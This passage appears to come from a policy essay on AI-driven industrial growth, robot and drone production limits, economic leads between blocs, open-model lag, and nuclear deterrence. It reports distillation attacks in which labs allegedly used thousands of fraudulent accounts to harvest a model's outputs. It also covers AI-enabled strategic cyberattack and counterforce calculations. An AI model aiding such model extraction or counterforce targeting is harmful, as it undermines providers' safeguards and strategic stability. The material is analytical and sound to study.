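| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If humanoid output kept growing at this rate, manufacturers would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that projection, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Also, most buyers want today's humanoids for research or marketing. In ChinaTalk's *The Robots Are Here*, Lily Ottinger says that most commercial customers of the Chinese manufacturer Unitree seem to use its robots for dancing.

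Company news from 2026 is mixed. According to BriefGlance's *AGIBOT Hits 10,000 Humanoid Robots, Accelerates Production 4x*, the Chinese company AgiBot went from 5,000 humanoids built to 10,000 in three months. That is a rate of 20,000 a year, more than Epoch's estimate for the whole world in 2025. But Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that in July Tesla was still installing the first production lines for its Optimus robot. Elon Musk told analysts that Optimus would be harder to scale up than any product Tesla had made before.

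### Wartime production and other shocks

Denain and Rivière compare how fast output grew before and after each shock. In the table, 2.8 means that factories made 2.8 times as much each year as the year before. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
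| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted attack drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière apply to robots the range from the most comparable cases, 1.4 to 2.2, which excludes rubber at the top and drones at the bottom. Drone output, for example, now grows about 1.3-fold a year. A shock at the low end would multiply that by 1.4, raising growth to about 1.8-fold a year, or a doubling every 14 months. They expect doubling times of 10 to 16 months for arms, wheeled robots and drones, and 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots.

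For humanoids, they imagine the shock coming at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 a year. Three years of growth at wartime rates would raise annual output to between 10 and 30 million by the end of 2030.

The wartime cases could understate or overstate how fast robot production can grow. Robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than tanks or shells, so companies might invest more and solve problems faster. But wartime governments could order car factories to make military vehicles, and no one would have that authority in a commercial boom. Synthetic rubber is perhaps the best precedent for humanoids, because that industry also started from almost nothing. It grew faster than any other case in the table, but even with enormous government funding it took four years to build.

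None of these cases comes close to the doubling times of days or weeks that *The Industrial Explosion* considers eventually possible. Even synthetic rubber production took more than five months to double.

### Factories and components

The time needed to build new factories delays any rapid increase in robot production. In China, a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months, but Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic if money is not a constraint. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, although converting an existing car plant can take as little as six to ten months.

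The number of factories looks manageable. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of floor space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000.

These figures depend on an output that no humanoid factory has yet reached. Agility Robotics' RoboFab plant makes between 150 and 500 robots a year and aims for 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume it could make 6,000, at least 12 times its present output. Their main evidence is that car factories make about as many vehicles per square foot as RoboFab would make robots at that rate.

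Components are a tighter limit. The world already makes enough cameras, batteries and bearings for a vast number of robots. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint. A reducer turns an electric motor's fast, weak spin into slower, stronger motion, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb.

Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers, which suit load-bearing joints such as hips, each year. A humanoid needs six, so the whole supply would be enough for 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times the humanoid output of 2025. Cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, set the same limit, because manufacturers make 2 million a year and each robot needs four. The practical limit is lower because other machines need these parts too. If humanoid output were 200,000 a year and doubled every nine months, it would reach 500,000 in about a year.

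The supply of reducers should rise with demand. Making them takes precision to within micrometres, but it doesn't require the clean rooms of a chip plant, and Chinese suppliers are investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 on present plans. After a sudden surge in demand, it might rise 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Torque sensors and the encoders that measure a joint's position would be the next limits, since the current supply of each would be enough for only about 1.25 million humanoids.

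These estimates assume a fairly simple robot. The current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and if most manufacturers followed that design, each robot might need three times as many reducers. Denain and Rivière reply that warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require such hands, and that better software has let robots do precise work with simple grippers. Their reply is reasonable for the first few million robots, but an industrial explosion also needs robots that can repair machines and wire buildings, which may take more dexterous and expensive hands.

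Considering both factories and components, Denain and Rivière find 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 if the shock comes in late 2027. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would need unusually good luck. These figures are lower than those from the wartime comparison because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. They are also more informative because they show which part shortages would limit output.

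Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, gives a much higher figure of a billion humanoids a year within five years, achieved mainly by converting car factories. Much of the disagreement comes from how robots are compared with cars, which Todd does by amount of material. BMW Group lists AEON, a wheeled humanoid at its Leipzig plant, at 60 kilograms, about a twenty-fifth of the weight of a typical car. The world makes roughly 90 million cars a year, so the same weight of material would make more than two billion such robots. Denain and Rivière compare floor space instead. On their figures, converting every car factory in the world would yield only about 80 million robots a year.

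Floor space seems the better guide, because fitting dozens of joints together takes room and time even if the robot is light. Neither comparison shows where the reducers would come from.

Higher output would also make each robot cheaper. Todd assumes that cost falls by 20% each time production doubles, so it halves after about three doublings. That rate is close to Davidson and Hadshar's figure for the whole economy. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, which would cut the price of a $100,000 humanoid to around $11,000.

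### What robots can do in a factory now

The demand shock in Epoch's scenario depends on a leap in robots' ability that has not yet happened, although robots are improving quickly. The best-known factory trial used a new Google DeepMind model, introduced in November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that humanoid robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany picked up loose metal brackets and placed them in the right containers, succeeding 96% of the time.

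The trial was a proof of concept. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line ran. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026) describes a wheeled humanoid that moved 60 containers an hour with a success rate above 90%. At that pace, a robot with a 96% success rate would need help more than twice an hour.

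Commercial users expect much higher reliability. *Where Autonomy Works*, an earlier Epoch report (Rivière and Denain, 2026), puts the reliability of robots in commercial warehouses above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%. The difference is largest in long jobs. If a job has 50 steps and any failure ruins it, a robot with 96% reliability at each step completes the job 13% of the time, while one with 99.9% reliability completes it 95% of the time. Robots that notice and correct their mistakes would do better.

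General-purpose language models can now control robots too, by writing and running code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave several models a simulated humanoid and ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts at each task and could keep its notes and code for ten scored attempts in new surroundings. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded in all ten scored attempts at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor, the task closest to factory work. But across all the models, only five dishes were placed in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

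Real robots are harder to control than simulated ones. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports tests of a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was the first model to unfold a T-shirt, which other models had tried and failed to do 143 times.

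Robots controlled by these models are still slow and expensive. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found that the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a test with real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model use, which would pay for nearly four hours of human work at the $30 an hour that Davidson and Hadshar assume. If progress continued for a year at its pace since September, the best model would complete nine in ten of these tasks, each in about three minutes and for $12. That projection is based on three months of unusually rapid improvement. At the slower pace of the past two years, the best model would complete about a quarter of the tasks after a year.

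Despite these results, robots are still far from running a factory unattended. In their February report, Rivière and Denain rated five industrial tasks, and only one, picking up and placing varied items, was in regular commercial use. In the laboratory, robots could connect cables inside a computer case only with serious limitations, and work on assembling unfamiliar furniture was at an early research stage. The newest models probably perform better than some of these ratings suggest. But the recent tests mostly cover moving, sorting and fitting objects, while running a factory also requires repairing broken machines, tracing the cause of defects and installing new production lines.

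The largest gap in February was transfer, Rivière and Denain's term for the ability to handle new objects and places without much retraining. Artificial Analysis changed the room and layout for every scored attempt, so its results show some progress on transfer. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) evaluated an earlier model on 12 sets of robot tests and concluded that the model had "largely crossed the threshold of embodied competence" but was not yet reliable and efficient enough for practical use.

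AI can also help by setting up machines that people now have to program. In an Anthropic experiment, human teams attempted tasks with a robot dog. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, did the tasks people had completed about 20 times faster than the quickest team, though it still struggled to move a beach ball precisely. Some specialists think manufacturing has few manual bottlenecks left, because fixed machines already do the repetitive work. If they are right, AI that can plan production and diagnose faults might automate much of a factory before humanoid robots have good hands.

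### How Epoch's figures fit with a yearly doubling

In Epoch's study, Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots factories make in a year, while the doubling time in Binder's model is for the whole stock of industrial equipment.

Robot output can therefore double many times while industry as a whole barely changes. At $100,000 each, the 16,000 humanoids of 2025 cost $1.6 billion, about 0.03% of the value of American factory buildings and equipment. Three million humanoids at Binder's assumed price of $30,000 would still cost less than 2% of that value.

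The forecasts are closer on the number of robots. If humanoid output grew at a steady rate from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030, the top of the range that Epoch finds plausible, factories would build about 7.5 million humanoids in those three years. If output doubled again in 2031, the total would reach about 22 million by the end of that year, close to Binder's fourth-year figure of 20 million without construction delays. If output reached only 3 million a year at the end of 2030, which Epoch considers clearly achievable, and then doubled, the total would be about 7 million. Epoch also counts the whole world's output, while Binder's model covers only the United States.

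Binder's figure of four people per robot assumes that robots work as fast as people, but Rivière and Denain found that they typically took three to ten times as long. At those speeds, a robot that never stopped would replace between 0.4 and 1.3 people. Binder's economy would therefore need at least three times as many robots to do the same work.

Epoch's construction times also affect the doubling time. Binder's simple economy doubles in 14 months if new equipment takes six months to start work, in 15 to 16 months if it takes nine months, and in 22 months if it takes two years, as in much of the West. Western builders would therefore have to work much faster, or convert existing plants, for the economy to come close to doubling every year.

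Comparing output with employment among the suppliers of reducers, machine tools and metals would help show whether robots were building the industrial base or people were still doing most of the work. A surge in humanoid output would not show this, because human workers could produce the first few million robots. If robots were building the industrial base, the suppliers' production would double in about a year while the number of people they employed stayed level or fell. If people were still doing most of the work, employment would rise with output, or growth would slow when companies ran short of skilled staff. Total energy production would be a clearer sign but a later one, since Binder expects its first doubling to take more than four years.

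### Why drones face the fewest limits

Drones could multiply much sooner than humanoids. The world made 16 million drones in 2025, a thousand times the number of humanoids, so a leader would not have to create a new industry. A typical small drone's electric motors turn its propellers directly, so it needs none of the precision reducers that limit humanoid production. Denain and Rivière expect propellers, and possibly chips, to run short eventually, but propeller production is much easier to expand than reducer production.

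Drone makers can also start without purpose-built factories. During the war in Ukraine, production of small attack drones began in workshops and reached more than two million a year. In Epoch's table, the war sped up yearly growth by a factor of only 1.2, probably because the table counts worldwide production, which makes a surge in one country look smaller.

Drones also need less skill than factory robots. Rivière and Denain found that robots that only have to navigate were already in commercial use, while most object-handling tasks were still in the laboratory. Jamming or camouflage can make it difficult for an attack drone to reach its target, but the drone doesn't have to grip or assemble anything. It also needs to work only once, so it can use cheaper parts than a robot meant to last for years.

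Denain and Rivière think the world could be making 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030 without reaching any hard limit. They call 300 to 500 million ambitious but physically plausible, and a billion still looks difficult. A swarm of millions, the lower end of what Amodei describes, would therefore not require an industrial explosion. Building billions would take several years even at the ambitious rate.

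However, most drones today are civilian, and an armed drone also needs explosives and a fuse. American and European shell production grew about 1.7-fold a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. If supplies of explosives grew at that rate, they would increase about fivefold in three years, while drone output would have to rise at least sixfold from its 2025 level to reach 100 million a year.

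## Whether rivals can catch up

A leader in weapons research or robot production has to stay ahead long enough to use its advantage, while its rivals keep growing and copy whatever they can.

### Why accelerating growth widens a lead

In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, Davidson explains when an economic lead grows by itself. Under steady exponential growth it doesn't. If one economy is eight times as large as another and both grow by 3% a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century. But if robots let an economy turn its output into more workers, a larger economy may also grow faster, and then the ratio widens. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

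Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year, each later one takes half as long as the one before, and a rival follows the same path three months behind.

| Years since the leader began | Leader's output | Rival's output | Ratio | Ratio if output doubled every year |
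|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.19 |
| 1.75 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1.19 |
| 1.94 | 32 | 6.4 | 5 | 1.19 |
| 1.98 | 128 | 7.5 | 17 | 1.19 |

The rival is three months behind in every row, but three months are worth more and more output as the doublings get shorter.

The equation makes output infinite after two years, so growth has to slow down before then. Whatever limit stops the leader, the rival reaches it three months later. In this example, the leader therefore has more than twice the rival's output for slightly less than half a year. Accelerating growth can turn a short head start into a huge advantage, but the leader would have to use it quickly.

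A difference in size can have the same effect as a head start. At 3% growth, a country with 50% more output than another is about 14 years ahead of it on the same path. If both later reach a doubling time of two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the larger country has 128 times the output.

Davidson suggests that a leader could make such an advantage permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that took most of the rest while far ahead would keep its share even after others matched its technology. This is the most speculative part of the essay, and Davidson leaves open whether a country could claim much more than its share of world output.

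### What a country would need to outgrow the world

The equation treats each economy as self-contained. Countries that trade grow more like a single economy, so the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If everyone had the same AI, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

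According to Forethought's essay, the United States could plausibly reach that level through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise relative to everyone else would take the American share from 25% to about 72%. The precedent is weak, because Britain's rise took four centuries and ended at 8%. An alliance would need less growth. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of world output. Losing any one of them would put the group below half, although the list omits other allies, such as South Korea.

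No country makes everything it needs. For example, ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. Davidson argues that even if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output by two thirds, a leader that had produced more than half of the world's output would still produce more than half. If its output doubled every year or faster, it would soon recover. It could also gradually reduce its dependence on trade. But Davidson assumes that both sides would lose the same share of their output. A leader that could no longer make chips might lose more, because it would also lose its supply of additional AI workers.

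Davidson finds one objection fairly convincing: rivals can copy the leader's technology. They can buy a robot and take it apart, or buy access to an AI model and train another model on its answers. Companies in the leading country would compete to make these sales. Most of the world's factories and workers are also abroad, so an American AI company could earn a great deal by directing German workers in German factories. The new robots would then be in Germany, as would the next generation they built.

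To stop this, a government would have to forbid many profitable sales and accept slower growth at home. Davidson concludes that a country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort of this kind. Such an effort would most likely come from an American-led alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian countries. It could also come from a small group that had seized power and used obedient AI to run the government, since that group could ignore the companies and voters who would object.

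A single company would be better coordinated but would start with much less. In Davidson's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI owns $1 trillion of equipment and has nine months before a competitor catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, so the company's equipment would have to double every month to match it in time. Davidson originally thought this was unlikely, because the first doubling would probably take about a year. He later found it more plausible if AI had already gone through a burst of self-improvement. Without that burst, a company has little chance of outgrowing the world this way.

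### Whether copying would speed up too

Some readers thought Davidson overestimated how much copying would help rivals. One argued that reverse engineering happens at a human pace, so if the leader's technology improved a hundred times as fast as before, its products would be obsolete long before anyone had copied them. Spying would become harder too, because few people would know the secrets once AI did the research.

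The Soviet copy of the B-29 bomber gives some idea of how quickly human engineers can copy a rival's weapon. Three B-29s landed in the Soviet Far East in 1944, and Soviet engineers took one apart. Their version first flew in 1947 and entered service in 1949, by which time American designers had moved on to jets.

Davidson answered that the rivals would have AI as well. An AI that can design a machine from scratch should be able to copy one at least as quickly, since it starts with more clues. Whether a rival can catch up then depends on how good its AI is. In the fast self-improvement scenario the two discussed, a rival six months behind might do research at about a hundredth of the leader's speed. At the ordinary pace of progress, six months would make much less difference.

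They also disagreed about timing. Davidson thought the rival would soon have equally good AI once a burst of self-improvement ended, and could then catch up if industry still needed years to grow. The reader expected AI and industry to accelerate together, so that the leader would already own most of the world's useful equipment by then. Current estimates of production growth support Davidson. In Binder's model, energy production cannot double within two years of full automation, and Denain and Rivière expect companies to spend much of the first year building robot factories. On these estimates, a lead of a few months in AI would end before the number of robots had grown very much.

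Established suppliers might also slow the leader down. If ASML disliked the leader's terms, it could wait six months and work with the second-place AI company. The reader replied that the leader could buy out ASML's suppliers, hire away its staff or sabotage the rival's AI. Davidson found the sabotage argument strongest, because sabotage may leave the rival years behind, which is too long for a supplier to wait.

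### RAND's model of a self-reinforcing lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, examines when a lead fades and when it reinforces itself. Its model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can completely replace human workers. The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and the hardware available to run it.

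In the simplest case both sides have plenty of hardware, and the leader's initial advantages have run out. Let *x* be the gap in AI quality and *z* the gap in use, each measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. Then

dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z

Each λ term describes how one gap changes by itself, and is negative if that gap shrinks, for instance because the follower copies the leader. β measures how much wider use improves a bloc's AI by producing data and experience, and ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use. When both λ terms are negative, the lead fades if λₓλ_z is greater than βρ and grows if it is smaller.

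Suppose each gap would shrink on its own at 20% a year, and the leader starts 1.5 times ahead in both quality and use. If β and ρ are both 0.1, copying outweighs the feedback, and after 20 years the leader is only 1.06 times ahead. If they are both 0.3, the feedback outweighs copying, and after 20 years the leader is about 20 times ahead. Sytsma calls the initial lead a first-mover advantage and the self-reinforcing pattern a decisive economic advantage.

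Scarce hardware limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but it can also protect the lead. The leader spends some of its higher income on chips and data centres, which let it run more AI, learn from using it and earn still more. This loop can continue even if the follower gradually copies the technology, as long as the leader's investment widens the gap faster than copying closes it.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different assumptions and head starts of three months to two years. The lead faded in 20 to 24% of the runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In 39 to 62%, the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years, which means it grew about 26 percentage points a year faster. A longer head start widened the eventual gap but hardly changed how often the lead faded.

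These percentages depend on which values went into the simulations, so they are not estimates of how likely dominance is. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in about five eighths of the runs, or roughly 2,500. A positive value means that better AI directly speeds up further AI progress, so in those runs the lead keeps growing by assumption.

Of the roughly 1,500 other runs, which cover a lead without recursive self-improvement, only 82 (between 5 and 6%) ended with a hundredfold gap. In 80 of the 82, the leader reached it by reinvesting its income in hardware. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about 14.5 years for these cases and 10 years for those with self-improvement. Across all the runs where the lead grew but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

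The follower would also have time to respond. In further simulations, it began strong measures to slow the leader's research and hardware growth once the leader was five times as rich. This prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improvement, but in only 12% of those with it. Weaker measures that began earlier tended to work better than strong ones that began late.

Nobody has measured β or ρ, so Sytsma let each vary between 0 and 1. The model also leaves out alliances and most trade, and an income gap is not the same as military control. The model is useful mainly because it shows that a lasting lead is possible without self-improvement. Under Sytsma's assumptions, such a lead is uncommon and takes more than a decade to become overwhelming.

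### How far behind the copies are

The best evidence on how quickly rivals catch up in AI comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the best open model on 3 December was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that a public Claude model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

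Open models have a longer lag in some skills that matter to security and industry. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten for earlier models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture.

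A few months' lag matters less at today's pace than it would in a fast burst of self-improvement. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of the tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. It estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind, able to handle tasks a little over half as long. Open models are also improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months. If weapons research ran at ten times its old speed, a three-month lag would leave a rival's weapons designs a little over two years behind, and a seven-month lag would leave them about five years behind. Both gaps are much smaller than the 20-to-30-year lead that Aschenbrenner describes in the Gulf War.

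However, all these comparisons use models the public can buy. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company that had automated its research might have good reason to keep its best system private, and outsiders would then underestimate its lead.

The lag is so short partly because of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI named the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies call distillation "the core" of these companies' AI strategy and say that it significantly shortens development.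 Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the agencies represent a rival government, so the figures on the scale of the copying are better evidence than the claims about how much it helped.

Distillation keeps a follower close behind the leader but does little to help it get ahead. It would also stop working if the leader no longer sold its best models. Rivals could still learn from what the leader announced. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its first reasoning model, o1, much easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph of how its performance improved with more computing power. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out.

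Espionage could give a rival a model that the leader never sold. A rival that stole the model's weights would get all of its abilities at once, whereas distillation reproduces only some of them. But to get a better model after that, the rival would have to continue the research itself or steal the next version too.

The rival would also need chips to run the model. Smugglers have brought some restricted American chips into China, but Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much computing power. If that is right, smuggling that raised China's total by half would still leave the United States with six times as much. If both sides ran the same model, the American copies could do about six times as much work.

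### What a copied model leaves out

Even with the same model and enough chips, a rival would still need its own factories, test results and skilled staff. The first Soviet atomic bomb shows how long this can take. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, gave it a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, which shortened the design work. The Soviet Union did not test its copy until August 1949, because it first had to find uranium, build a reactor and produce the plutonium.

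Automated researchers would face similar gaps. An AI model does not contain the classified records of past nuclear tests that American weapons scientists use to check their simulations. It would also lack data on exactly how an enemy's jamming affects a drone unless someone had collected that data in battle. Much of what chipmakers know is in their employees' heads or on machines with no internet connection, so neither the leader's AI nor a copy of it would contain that knowledge without the chipmakers' help.

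AI might rediscover some manufacturing knowledge, and a rival could buy or build the rest, but that would take longer than downloading a model. Sytsma notes in *Decisive Economic Advantage* that more efficient models can close a gap in AI ability without closing the gap in infrastructure. A lead in factories and suppliers is therefore likely to last longer than a lead in models, and the country that has one may not have the other.

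### When the AI leader is not the industrial leader

In their Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill raise the possibility that a state that loses the AI race could still win in industry. China is the obvious candidate. It produces somewhat under 30% of world manufacturing output, compared with about 17% for the United States, and it installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. It also has the humanoid robot makers AgiBot and Unitree, as well as suppliers of precision reducers and of the batteries and rare earths that American drones need.

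If two economies both double every year, the one with twice the industry is effectively a year ahead. China's manufacturing output is about 1.7 times America's, which puts it roughly nine months ahead. Dan Wang estimates that America leads in AI by six to nine months. This simple calculation suggests that the United States would at best match China's output and might remain somewhat behind, even though its robots started work first.

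The speed of construction could matter more than either lead. A new factory takes about half as long to build in China as in most Western countries, so Binder's simple economy would double there every 16 to 17 months instead of every 22. If the two countries began with equal industry and the United States automated nine months earlier, China would overtake it about three years after the American start. This would happen sooner if China began with more factories, and not at all if American builders learned to build as fast as Chinese ones.

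Sytsma also considers that China's ability to build infrastructure and put technology to use could give it an advantage even without the best models. It would need models good enough to run robots, but it could download those within months if the present lag continues. The AI leader could not acquire a supply chain that quickly.

Allies could make up much of the American shortfall. Germany and Japan are strong in robots and machine tools, and the United States, the European Union and Japan together manufacture more than China does. This advantage depends on their cooperation, so alliances matter as much in the industrial contest as they do in Davidson's trading blocs.

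China's main weakness is computing power. At Binder's figure of one server for about 130 workers, robots doing the work of 100 million people would need about 770,000 servers, costing roughly $330 billion. China could afford that, but it would have to make the chips or obtain them despite American restrictions. The calculation is very uncertain because it depends on Binder's assumption about the computing power of a human brain. If robots need much less computing power than Binder assumes, China's shortage of chips would hardly slow its factories. If they need much more, the United States could run far more robots than China, provided it could build them.

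## Whether deterrence would hold against a leader

To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a leader would have to take away its ability to strike back, because a country that can still destroy the leader's cities can refuse its demands. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment wrote about this problem in *Foreign Affairs* and, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, described three ways a leader might solve it. The leader could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the rival launches.

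Any of these would have to work almost perfectly. If 100 of the rival's warheads survived a first strike and the leader's defences stopped 95% of them, five would still get through. The table keeps the 95% interception rate and varies the number of surviving warheads.

| Warheads that survive the first strike | Average number that arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% |
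| 20 | 1 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 77% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 90% |

A leader that wanted a 90% chance of escaping unharmed could leave its rival with at most two warheads. If the rival had started with 600, the first strike would have to destroy 99.7% of them. The calculation assumes that each interception succeeds or fails independently. In practice, a single flaw, such as a decoy that fools every interceptor, could let nearly all the surviving warheads through.

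Specialists disagree about whether a strike would have to destroy a rival's entire arsenal. Winter-Levy says most academics think that destroying 90% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. The American government has long followed a different approach, called damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. The answer depends on what a particular government will tolerate, so technology can't settle it. A dictator willing to lose several cities might act on an advantage that an elected government would never use.

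### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, and shipping is making the ocean noisier. Modern submarines are so quiet that nuclear-powered ones have collided underwater. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar, which may pick up the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the strongest case that a disarming strike could work. Large constellations of satellites would search the oceans with radar and with pulses of light, which in clear weather can detect a submarine down to about 200 metres. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. Pimpale thinks AI-assisted research could make these projects cheap enough by the mid-2030s for a disarming strike to become realistic.

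The submarine's owner would respond, perhaps by jamming or sabotaging sensors, or by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China also keep their boats fairly close to home, where they can protect them. Winter-Levy cites a paper by Tom Stefanick, who analyzes these moves and countermoves and concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years. If AI tripled the pace of undersea research, 20 years of progress would take less than seven years, but some of that progress would make submarines harder to find.

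The United States tracked Soviet submarines fairly well between the 1960s and the 1980s, because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. One part of a country's nuclear force can therefore be vulnerable for years, though the American advantage never came close to what a disarming strike would require. If a rival had ten boats at sea and the leader had a 95% chance of locating each, the leader would have only a 60% chance of locating them all. A single boat can carry as many as 200 warheads, and defences that stopped 95% of those would let ten through.

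### Mobile missiles and silos

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels and under netting and move at night or under cloud. AI is better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so anyone can get pictures to train a recognition system.

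A truck-mounted launcher can move while the attacking missile is in flight. If it averages 50 km an hour and the missile takes 30 minutes, the launcher could be anywhere within 25 km of where the attacker last saw it, an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres. A submarine close to the coast could fire a missile on a low path that arrives in ten minutes, which would shrink the area to about 220 square kilometres. Doubling the launcher's speed would quadruple either area. Roads and terrain would limit where the launcher could go, so the real areas would be smaller.

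Owners can also cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers or, in a crisis, shoot at the satellites. Most of these measures need no advanced AI, so a rival that had fallen far behind could still adopt them. Pimpale argues that radar satellites would expose the launchers but doesn't discuss dummies, which is a serious gap. AI could also improve deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI may act as a "fog of war machine" and so help deterrence survive.

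Missiles in silos can't be hidden, and accurate warheads could destroy them. But a country that detects the attack may fire its missiles before the warheads land. A ten-minute flight would leave it very little time to decide, which is one reason attacking missiles that fast would make a crisis so dangerous.

### Command networks and strategic cyberattack

A state might prevent anyone from ordering the use of a rival's nuclear weapons, rather than attack the weapons themselves. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and radio stations. Some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit would probably not destroy them, and AI can't change that.

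The networks may be easier to attack with software. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a RAND paper, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons why states have almost always used cyber weapons for limited, tactical purposes: attackers could not predict the effects with confidence, secrecy rules got in their way, and they had too few experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer considers the shortage of experts the most important limit and expects AI agents to relieve it. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, similarly attributes the modest role of cyberattacks in Russia's invasion of Ukraine partly to the months of planning and thousands of hours of labour that each sophisticated attack takes.

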